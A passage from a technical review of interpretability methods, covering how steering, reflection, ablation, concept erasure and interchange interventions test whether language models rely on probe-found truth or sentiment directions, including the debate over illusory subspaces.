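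Comparing a vector with random directions cannot rule out that it only promotes a particular answer word. One of the directions Lampinen and colleagues found promoted "Yes" in an empty context. One can test for this by changing what the answer word means. On the Chicago prompt, a push toward truth should make TRUE more likely after "This statement is:" and FALSE more likely after "The opposite of this statement is:". A vector that only promotes the word TRUE would make TRUE more likely in both cases.

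### Reflecting activations

Mallen and colleagues used a different intervention that has no strength to choose. They reflected each activation to the opposite side of the average along the probe direction,

$$h' = h - 2\big(w^\top(h - \mu_h)\big)w,$$

where $w$ has length one and $\mu_h$ is the average activation in the probe's training data. An activation two units above the average along $w$ moves to two units below it, while everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. If the model's answer depended entirely on this direction, an AUROC of 0.9 should become about 0.1.

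Reflection gives the same result for $w$ and $-w$, so an investigator can use it before deciding which end of a CCS direction means true. Mallen and colleagues did not need this property because their probes were trained with labels. Like an interchange intervention, reflection also adapts to the natural range of the activations, so it moves them only slightly along a direction with little variance.

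Mallen and colleagues applied reflection to the models they had trained to make mistakes when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and checked how well the outputs still matched Bob's answers, using 300 examples per experiment. Reflection along the mean difference affected the outputs much more than reflection along logistic regression or Fisher discriminant directions, in line with the steering results in Llama 2. In early layers, however, reflection along any of these directions could make the outputs random. The researchers think this was probably because reflection moved the activations outside their usual range. An AUROC of 0.5 after reflection is therefore not good evidence of a truth direction, but a fall well below 0.5 is better evidence because random outputs would not consistently reverse the answers.

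Effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the mean difference had transferred best between contexts. Mallen and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up over the remaining layers and obscure the effect. A model can also hold the same information in several places, in which case changing it in one place would have little effect.

### When steering has no effect

A null result can come from the wrong vector, site, strength, context or behaviour, or from a direction that has no effect. The most useful check is to steer at the same site and on the same prompts with a mean-difference vector computed from labelled statements of settled fact. If this vector works and the CCS weights don't, the site and behaviour are suitable and the problem is the CCS vector. The investigator can then try the mean difference computed from CCS's pseudo-labels. If that works, CCS sorted the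 statements correctly but its weights gave a poor steering direction.

If the labelled vector also fails, the site may be wrong. Swapping the whole residual-stream vector there tests this. If the swap changes the answer but no single vector does, the relevant information may occupy several directions, or its direction may vary between statements.

The side effect $K$ helps to judge whether the push was strong enough. If $K$ is close to zero even at the largest strength, the push was too weak to test anything. If $K$ is large and the behaviour still doesn't change, a weak push is unlikely to be the reason.

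Context matters because a direction's effect can reverse during a conversation, and the model may assign little probability to the answer words in some prompts. Plotting the effect for individual prompts would show reversals that an average hides.

The measure of behaviour may also be too coarse to show an effect. In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker's push along the mean difference, at 10% of the activation's length, raised the true answer's log-likelihood by 0.33 relative to the best false answer, which increases its odds by 39%. But a true answer that started one unit behind would still lose, and a count of correct answers would show no change. The null result in *The Truth Was Never Gone* also rests on a count of truthful answers, and measuring log-odds could have shown whether the pushes had any effect.

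Steering can fail because the behaviour is too much to expect from one vector. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. A supervised probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems to predict whether its final answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But steering along directions taken from probes did not improve the model's answers. Kirin limits this conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes in the study. A signal that the reasoning is going well may be a result of good reasoning, and strengthening it would not supply a missing step in a proof. A better test would measure a behaviour that such a signal could plausibly control, such as whether the model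 checks its work or declines to answer.

Even after these checks, a null result should come with a confidence interval. An NIE of 0.02 with an interval from $-0.05$ to $0.09$ rules out an effect larger than about a tenth of the natural gap for that vector, site and prompt. An interval from $-0.4$ to $0.44$ does not rule out an effect larger than the 0.31 that CCS achieved on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B.

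## Ablating the direction

Unlike steering, ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction in its ordinary processing. After an ablation, an investigator should check separately whether a newly trained probe can still recover the concept and whether the model's behaviour changes. The behaviour can change even if a new probe still recovers the concept, for example because the model holds several copies of the information and later layers use only the ablated one.

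### Projecting out a direction or fixing it at its mean

Let $u$ be the direction to remove, scaled to length one. Projecting it out means replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u,$$

which sets the component along $u$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. Mean ablation instead gives every activation the same average component,

$$h' = h - \big(u^\top (h - \mu)\big)\,u,$$

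where $\mu$ is the average activation at that layer and token position over texts of the same kind.

Both versions erase all differences between texts along $u$, so a fresh probe does equally well after either. Their effects on the model can be very different, because zero may be far from any natural value. Suppose true statements average 24 along $u$ and false ones 20. Mean ablation moves a typical statement by 2 units, to 22. Projecting out moves it by 20 or more, which is at least five times the natural gap between the classes. This equals mean ablation plus a steering push of $-22$. If the output changes, the investigator can't tell whether the lost information or the push caused it. The mean is therefore usually the safer reference. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that it also gives the smallest edit. Adding a constant shift $c$ to a removal that keeps the mean increases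 the average squared change by $\lVert c\rVert^2$.

The mean is not always neutral for the model. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ablated directions that separate English from Chinese in two small models. Each direction was a principal component, but Srivastav used language labels to choose which one. The mean came from equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so setting the component to its mean put every text halfway between the languages. At the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, this reduced the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 0.89 to 0.18. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the share fell from 0.93 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that the models fall back on English when the language signal is missing.

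A truth ablation could likewise make a model print FALSE for every statement. It is therefore better to measure how much of the gap between true and false statements disappears than to average the change over all statements:

$$\text{share of gap lost} = 1 - \frac{\ell'_{\text{true}} - \ell'_{\text{false}}}{\ell_{\text{true}} - \ell_{\text{false}}},$$

where $\ell'$ is the log-odds after ablation. If the averages were $+3$ and $-3$ before ablation and are $-1$ and $-2$ after it, the model has lost $1 - 1/6 \approx 83\%$ of the gap.

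### Why removing an accurate direction may change little

An example from the discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* shows how ablating an accurate probe's direction can leave true and false statements separable. Suppose activations have 20 coordinates, with every true statement at $(1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one at $(-1, \dots, -1)$. Any single coordinate is enough to classify every statement correctly. If an investigator deletes one coordinate, a new probe can do just as well using the other 19. If the investigator instead deletes the diagonal direction $(1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{20}$, both classes move to the origin and no probe can separate them.

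The effect on the model's behaviour depends on how the later layers use the coordinates. If they add up all 20, deleting one narrows the gap between true and false from 40 to 38, or by 5%. If they use only the first coordinate, deleting it removes the whole gap, even though a newly trained probe still classifies perfectly. Deleting the second coordinate would then have no effect, although it classifies as accurately as the first. Deleting the diagonal removes the gap in both cases.

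The two checks can therefore come out in four ways:

| | Behaviour changes more than under the controls | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh probe fails** | The model relies on the concept, or on something removed along with it | The model does not need the concept here, or later layers restore it |
| **Fresh probe succeeds** | The model probably uses this direction, but the information is also available elsewhere | The model may be using another copy of the information |

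For real activations, much depends on the angle between the removed direction and the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. If $c$ is the cosine between them, the class averages after removal are still

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}\;\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$$

apart. With a cosine of 0.9, 44% of the distance remains. A steering push along the same direction still has 90% of its length along the mean difference, so a direction can be good enough for steering but too imprecise for removal.

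Ablation works particularly badly when the probe's weights cancel noise. In the two-coordinate example from earlier, deleting the probe direction $(1, -0.9)$ lowers the AUROC of a fresh probe from 0.95 to 0.63, so some information remains. If the later layers compute the sum $h_1 + h_2$, about 94% of the gap in that sum remains, and an investigator would probably conclude that the model doesn't use truth. Deleting the mean difference $(1, 0)$ instead lowers a fresh probe's AUROC to chance and closes the gap completely.

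### Recursive CCS and the Roger–Burns dispute

Roger tested how much information remains after removing a CCS direction. He fitted CCS probes over 20 rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. He calls the procedure recursive CCS and credits the idea to Nora Belrose.

When he trained the probes on all datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA. Removing the first CCS direction from that model's activations lowered the accuracy of a new CCS probe from 92% to 91%. When he then removed the mean difference between statements labelled true and false, the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression dropped to about 50%. These experiments measured only what probes could recover, not whether removing a direction changed UnifiedQA's answers.

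Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs. Combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too. Even if each direction is either included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ possible combinations, over a million.

Burns thought that Roger had probably found many ways to separate the same two clusters. If true and false statements form well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes fit between them. Burns considered probes equivalent for his purposes if they sorted the statements the same way, whatever the angles between them. He took the result for the mean difference as a sign that there is, in effect, one truth-like direction.

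A commenter gave a mathematical reason why one direction is enough. Suppose the score $v^\top h$ of some linear probe gives the feature exactly, up to a constant, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. After someone removes the direction $\Sigma v$, any remaining score $w^\top h$ has $w^\top \Sigma v = 0$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^\top h,\; v^\top h) = w^\top \Sigma v = 0,$$

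and no remaining score is correlated with the feature. For the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma v$ points along the mean difference, as in the earlier conversion from weights to a pattern. The commenter added that CCS doesn't fail at removing information so much as never attempt it, since its objective only asks for a good classifier.

This argument also weakens Burns's inference. Another commenter built artificial data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the label, removed the mean difference, and found that no linear classifier then worked. Suppose a model represents what it takes to be true along one coordinate and what most people believe along another, and each agrees with the labels on 90% of statements, with independent errors. The mean difference then weights both coordinates equally. Removing it leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which has the same average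 for true and false statements. Probes would drop to 50% accuracy even though the model had two distinct features.

Comparing the probes' errors would be a better test, and Burns said he wanted to know whether their predictions differed. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% must agree on between 83% and 99% of questions. Agreement near 84%, the approximate rate expected if their errors were independent, would support Roger, while agreement near 99% would support Burns because the probes would be almost the same classifier.

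Burns and Roger agree that a plain CCS direction is a poor choice for ablation. Burns suspected the same of supervised linear probes, and Roger found that ablating a logistic regression direction leaves about as much recoverable information as ablating a CCS direction. Ablating the mean difference computed from CCS's pseudo-labels should remove more of that information.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

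Roger's 50% follows closely from a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. "Better" here refers to expected loss, for any convex loss such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. With two classes, its formula simplifies to

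$$r(h) = h - \frac{w^\top (h - \mu)}{w^\top \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The vector $w$ points along the noise-cancelling probe direction. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, and the probe's score sets the size of that multiple. In the two-coordinate example, the average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for fixing the first coordinate at its mean. LEACE needs labels, but an investigator could supply pseudo-labels. The guarantee would then apply to the pseudo-labels, and to truth only to the extent that the pseudo-labels match it.

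Erasure that makes the class averages equal can still leave information about the classes. Suppose that after erasure all false statements score 0 along some direction, while 80% of true ones score 1 and 20% score $-4$. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 90% of a balanced set correctly, and the AUROC is 0.8. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes the same warning about AUROC. A later layer that applies a threshold could use the remaining information, so a small nonlinear probe is worth testing as well as a linear one.

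*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 study, compared several directions on classification, steering and removal. The data are pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting one's mask on a visit to a pet store or to a nursing home. The model was Llama-2-7b-chat. Some directions needed no labels, except to decide which end meant "pleasant":

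- the k-means direction
- the top principal component of the single scenarios
- the top principal component of the differences within pairs
- the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate"

The study compared these with the labelled mean difference, logistic regression and random directions.

Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%. "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78%, and random directions reached about 60% in later layers. For steering, the researchers scaled each vector to half the length of the labelled mean difference and added it, then used a separate sentiment classifier to compare the texts from positive and negative steering. Most directions worked, particularly in middle layers, but logistic regression steered clearly worse than the others in later layers.

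Removing the directions gave a different ranking. The researchers projected out each direction, then trained a new linear classifier on the half of the training data not used to find it. Only the labelled mean difference, LEACE and the top component of the pair differences removed much information. K-means and the top component of single scenarios did poorly, and removing the logistic regression or "Love" minus "Hate" direction made no visible difference. So removing a direction that classifies and steers well can leave the concept almost intact, as the cosine formula suggests.

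The researchers say that no purely unsupervised method worked well for removing the direction. Their result for pair differences partly contradicts this, since that method uses the pairing of scenarios but not which one is more pleasant. The method is essentially the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues tested alongside CCS. The study did not measure how removal affected the text the model wrote, so it does not show whether the model relies on the direction.

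The fresh probe needs separate training data because the removal can overfit to the examples used to compute it. When the researchers trained the probe on the same examples they had used to compute the mean difference or LEACE, its accuracy fell to about 50%. When they trained it on separate examples, accuracy stayed above 50%, because the removal had equalised the averages in the first sample but not quite in the second.

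### Measuring the effect on behaviour

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed grammatical properties using labels and iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the classifier's directions, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common class.

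Elazar and colleagues found a clear case of information that BERT doesn't need at its last layer. A probe on that layer identified the start of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the more common class. After they removed this information, BERT predicted 94.2% of words correctly, compared with 94.0% before. They suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer, so the null result applies only there. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

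"Amnesic Probing" introduced two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to check that the damage comes from losing the property rather than from losing that many dimensions. The second gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer, to check that the missing property accounts for the loss. This control is lenient because the labels alone can improve the model's predictions. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the removal.

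The random control can overturn a result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. The table shows BERT's word accuracy after removal, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

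| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties, while the other methods used at most 45. For the first two properties, random projections did more damage than INLP, so INLP's large effects are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE caused smaller losses, but their results are much more convincing because removing random directions caused almost no loss.

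Ablating a single random direction is too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds about 1/4,096 of the variance on average. If the probe direction holds 5%, ablating it changes the activations about 200 times as much, in squared distance. The control should therefore include changes of equal size, for example by adding to each activation a random vector as long as the change the ablation makes.

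Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, matched sizes in another way. They used labelled texts to find directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models. Probes given only the positions along these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. The directions span seven dimensions, so each control removed seven random dimensions. They then removed only the fraction of the emotion component that changed the activations by the same amount as the control did.

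On tweets, this reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random removal did in the smaller model and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These figures show whether the emotion directions matter more than others for a change of a given size. They are less informative about whether the model relies on the emotion component, because matching a small random change can leave most of that component in place. An investigator who wants to test reliance should also report the full ablation.

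Another control is to test the model on unrelated tasks. If ablating a truth direction also makes the model worse at grammar or simple arithmetic, the loss on the Chicago prompt may come from general damage. The divergence $K$ on neutral text, used earlier for steering, also measures general damage and doesn't require choosing a task.

### When later layers restore what an ablation removed

An ablation may have no effect because later layers recover the information. They can copy it from token positions that the investigator did not ablate, or compute it again from what remains in the activations.

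Elazar and colleagues measured how well BERT recovers a property in later layers after it is removed from an earlier one. They used INLP to remove coarse part-of-speech information from one layer, then trained new probes on all the layers above it. The probes lost about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was higher up. BERT could see every word in these tests. When the word to be predicted was hidden, BERT instead recovered less after removals in the lower layers. INLP removes only linear information, so later layers could have rebuilt the property from nonlinear information that remained.

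An investigator with a null result should train a new probe on each later layer's activations from the ablated run, to check whether the concept reappears. If it does, the next step is to remove it from every layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the removals must be fitted in order, from the first layer to the last. Each removal changes the activations that reach the next layer, so removals fitted on the unmodified model may miss part of the concept.

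Belrose et al. (2023) used this procedure, called concept scrubbing, to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models. In LLaMA-13B, the prediction loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.66. They conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from ignoring the context and predicting each token from its overall frequency. Losing information about grammar should not by itself make a model worse than that, so some of the increase probably came from unfamiliar activations disrupting later layers.

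Ablating a direction at only one token position can also hide its effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and nouns that carry no sentiment themselves. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Ablating it only at commas removed 36%, so ablating it only at emotional words could have missed much of the effect.

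A null result can also mean that the ablation made a smaller change than steering did. In Srivastav's experiments on Qwen, steering from Chinese toward English worked across the middle layers, but ablating the language direction in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 0.89. Later layers may have restored the language signal. But the ablation also set the component to the midpoint between the two languages, which moved a typical Chinese text only half the distance between them, while one successful steering push, at layer 18, moved it twice the full distance. Setting the component to the English average instead would make the comparison fairer.

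### Activations that no input would produce

The opposite error is to treat damage from unnatural activations as evidence of reliance. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a way to check the intervention itself before looking at the model's behaviour. They trained separate "validation" probes on normal activations and applied them to the altered ones. Completeness measures how closely the probe for the target property gives the intended result. For a removal, this means equal probabilities for all values. Selectivity measures how little the probes for other properties change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$,

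$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S},$$

so an intervention that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. All the interventions used labels. In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but moves the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of removing the component. Its completeness was 1.00, its selectivity 0.72 and its reliability 0.83. No method was reliable in every layer.

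They suggest that removal did worse because it has no natural counterpart. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, but no English noun lacks number. The validation probes had therefore not been trained on anything like the altered activations. The same objection applies to truth, since a statement about Chicago that is neither true nor false would be an unusual input.

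A simpler reason may also be that the validation probe, which stays fixed, uses a different copy of the information from the one removed, and so keeps giving confident answers. A fresh probe would detect the same leftover information, but the fixed probe is more like the later layers, which don't adapt to the ablation either, so both are worth running. If a fresh probe fails but the fixed one still gives confident answers, the fixed probe is responding to inputs it was not trained for, and the later layers may be responding just as arbitrarily.

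An interchange intervention avoids part of this problem because each component it inserts comes from a real input. Tigges and colleagues used k-means and the top principal component to find unsupervised directions in the activations of positive and negative adjectives, then exchanged components along these directions between prompts of opposite sentiment. The table shows how much this changed the difference between the positive and negative answers' logits in Pythia-1.4b, where 100% would be a complete reversal.

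| Direction | Simple film-review prompts | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 67% | 22% |
| Top principal component | 63% | 18% |
| Labelled mean difference | 74% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 31% |
| DAS | 110% | 47% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The unsupervised directions did nearly as well as the labelled mean difference on the simple prompts. All the methods did much worse on real reviews, which included only phrases that the model already classified correctly. Each figure comes from the layer where that method worked best, so effects at a layer chosen in advance could well be smaller.

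## When an intervention works on a direction the model does not normally use

An interchange intervention takes every value from a real input, but it combines one component of one activation with the rest of another, which may produce a combination that never occurs in the model's normal operation. Steering can move an activation outside its natural range more directly. Suppose a unit in a later layer switches on only when an activation's position along some direction exceeds 5, and then raises the logit of TRUE. If ordinary texts lie between −2 and 2, they never switch the unit on. Adding 8 along the direction switches it on for every text, and the model prints TRUE because of a unit that ordinary inputs never activate.

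### An illusory direction in two dimensions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even swaps of natural size can activate such a route. Suppose a feed-forward block in a model produces two coordinates. The first is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every statement, but if it changed, later layers would add six times its value to the log-odds of TRUE. The model gets its answer from information that bypasses this block, which gives log-odds of $+3$ for true statements and $-3$ for false ones. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

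Swapping either coordinate between a true and a false statement changes nothing, and neither does swapping both. But consider the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The true statement has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ along it and the false one $-1/\sqrt2$, so an interchange adds $\sqrt2\,v$ to the false statement's activation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

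The second coordinate is now 1, which raises the log-odds from $-3$ to $+3$. The normalized indirect effect is 1, although the model never uses this block to tell true from false.

Mean ablation gives the same false positive. Setting the component along $v$ to its average, zero, moves the true statement to $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the false one to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Both then have log-odds of 0, so the whole gap disappears.

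The statements here differ only in the first coordinate, so the top principal component and k-means would both return $(1, 0)$, and a swap along that direction correctly has no effect. CCS is less predictable because its loss doesn't depend on the weight of a coordinate that never varies. A random starting weight on the dormant coordinate can therefore remain after training unless a penalty shrinks it, though this is an inference from the objective. The risk is greatest for methods that search for a large effect, such as DAS, because the diagonal has the largest effect in this example. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions has the largest effect.

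### The illusion in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden units of that block and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped components along these directions between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names, objects and sentence templates that DAS had not seen. The block multiplies its 3,072 hidden values by a weight matrix to get the 768 values it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space can't affect anything later.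 A direction in the hidden space can therefore be split exactly into a connected and a disconnected part. For the residual stream, they took the connected part to be the part within the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads can use.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two names are equally likely on average.

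| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
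| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the feed-forward block, the direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output, and swapping the whole block slightly helps the model give the right name. In the residual stream, the part that can influence the output works almost as well alone as the full direction. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require anything the block learned. They expect illusory directions in most feed-forward blocks between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream.

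### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural inputs nearly always vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, so in their view a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. They argue that the proposed test would therefore reject genuine directions.

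Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal, but swapping along the diagonal of the first two values, from input 5 into input 1, also changes the output to 5, by turning $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. Wu and colleagues applied the split to the genuine direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along that part gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine direction appears illusory.

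This result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues left the connected part at its shorter length and state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But scaling it to length one, as the interchange formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The illusory diagonal has the same connected part apart from its length, so it also passes the rescaled test. The split therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, where only one direction affects the single output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward block, where the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

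Another objection is that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the model's answer. For example, it falls by about half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Wu and colleagues reproduced the low rate of changed answers in the feed-forward block (4%) and interpret it as a failure to find any relevant structure. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces these odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

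Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on single pairs of facts, for example to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction fitted and tested on one pair may only produce the answer it was trained to produce. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used separate test sentences.

Part of the disagreement remains. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one, and that the feed-forward block could contain two real signals that cancel each other out. They consider such cancellation unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in so many blocks. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. On either view, a swap along one direction can have an effect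 that a swap of the whole block does not, so the effect alone doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

The whole-vector swap also provides a general reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive how the effect of a part relates to that of the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation. For small changes, a swap along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

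$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta).$$

Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects sum to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal has an effect of $+6$ and the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, has an effect of $-6$. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

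The largest possible effect depends on the angle $\phi$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. As a multiple of the effect of the whole swap, it is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\phi}\right),$$

and the direction that reaches it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. At 60° the maximum is 1.5. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, which gives a maximum of 3.3.

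They trained DAS at this position in fourteen models. With the usual loss, which rewards a higher probability of the target answer, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole swap, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that training targeted the effect of the whole swap, DAS typically came within 3% of that effect. Most of the excess therefore came from the usual loss.

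In six smaller models, swapping along the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one film review, swapping the whole vector at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping along the DAS direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9%. The DAS swap had worked mostly by making the last position attend more to "cherished", which the natural difference between the reviews did not do.

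Another example is the 110% that DAS reached in the sentiment experiment of Tigges and colleagues. They intervened at every position of a layer, where swapping the whole vectors gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 115%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the excess over 100% may be noise. Either way, the excess isn't evidence that the direction captures sentiment better than the full activations do.

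An investigator should report the effect of an unsupervised direction next to that of the whole swap at the same site. A larger effect from the direction does not prove that it is illusory. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole swap, although other evidence supports that direction. A whole swap can also miss a real contribution if the model stores the same information at two positions. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much each site added when they swapped it together with another part of the sentence.

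### Related and redundant steering vectors

A vector can also steer a model because it represents something related to the intended concept. This may be why the mean difference between likely and unlikely text steered LLaMA-2-13B, since true Spanish translations are more probable text than false ones.

An interchange on negated translations could test whether the direction represents truth or text probability, because Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between the two in these statements. One could take the component along this direction from a true statement, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'goat'", and insert it into a false negated statement. If the direction represents truth, TRUE should become more likely. If it represents probability and the model treats probable text as a sign of truth, TRUE should become less likely, because the true statement is the less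 probable one. Adding the vector can't separate these explanations, because it makes TRUE more likely under both.

Steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. In an experiment described on an online forum in 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors that made a language model write code, though the last ones did so less reliably. These vectors may all contain a small component of the same effective direction. If 800 of them have the same cosine $c$ with that direction, then $800c^2 \le 1$, so $c$ is at most 0.035. The original vector had a length of 7, while the later ones needed a length of about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation by 0.7 along the shared direction, the same distance as the original vector would with a cosine of 0.1.

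If this explanation is right, the sum of the vectors should lie close to the shared direction and steer the model at a much smaller length. The average is a poor test because eight perpendicular vectors of length 20 have an average of length only 7, and the later vectors don't work individually at that length. Steering with different vectors at layer 8 also led to nearly parallel activations at layer 16, but steering with random vectors did not. Later layers can therefore turn quite different interventions into similar changes. So even if a CCS direction steers the model well, many directions perpendicular to it may also do so.

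### Stricter tests for a positive result

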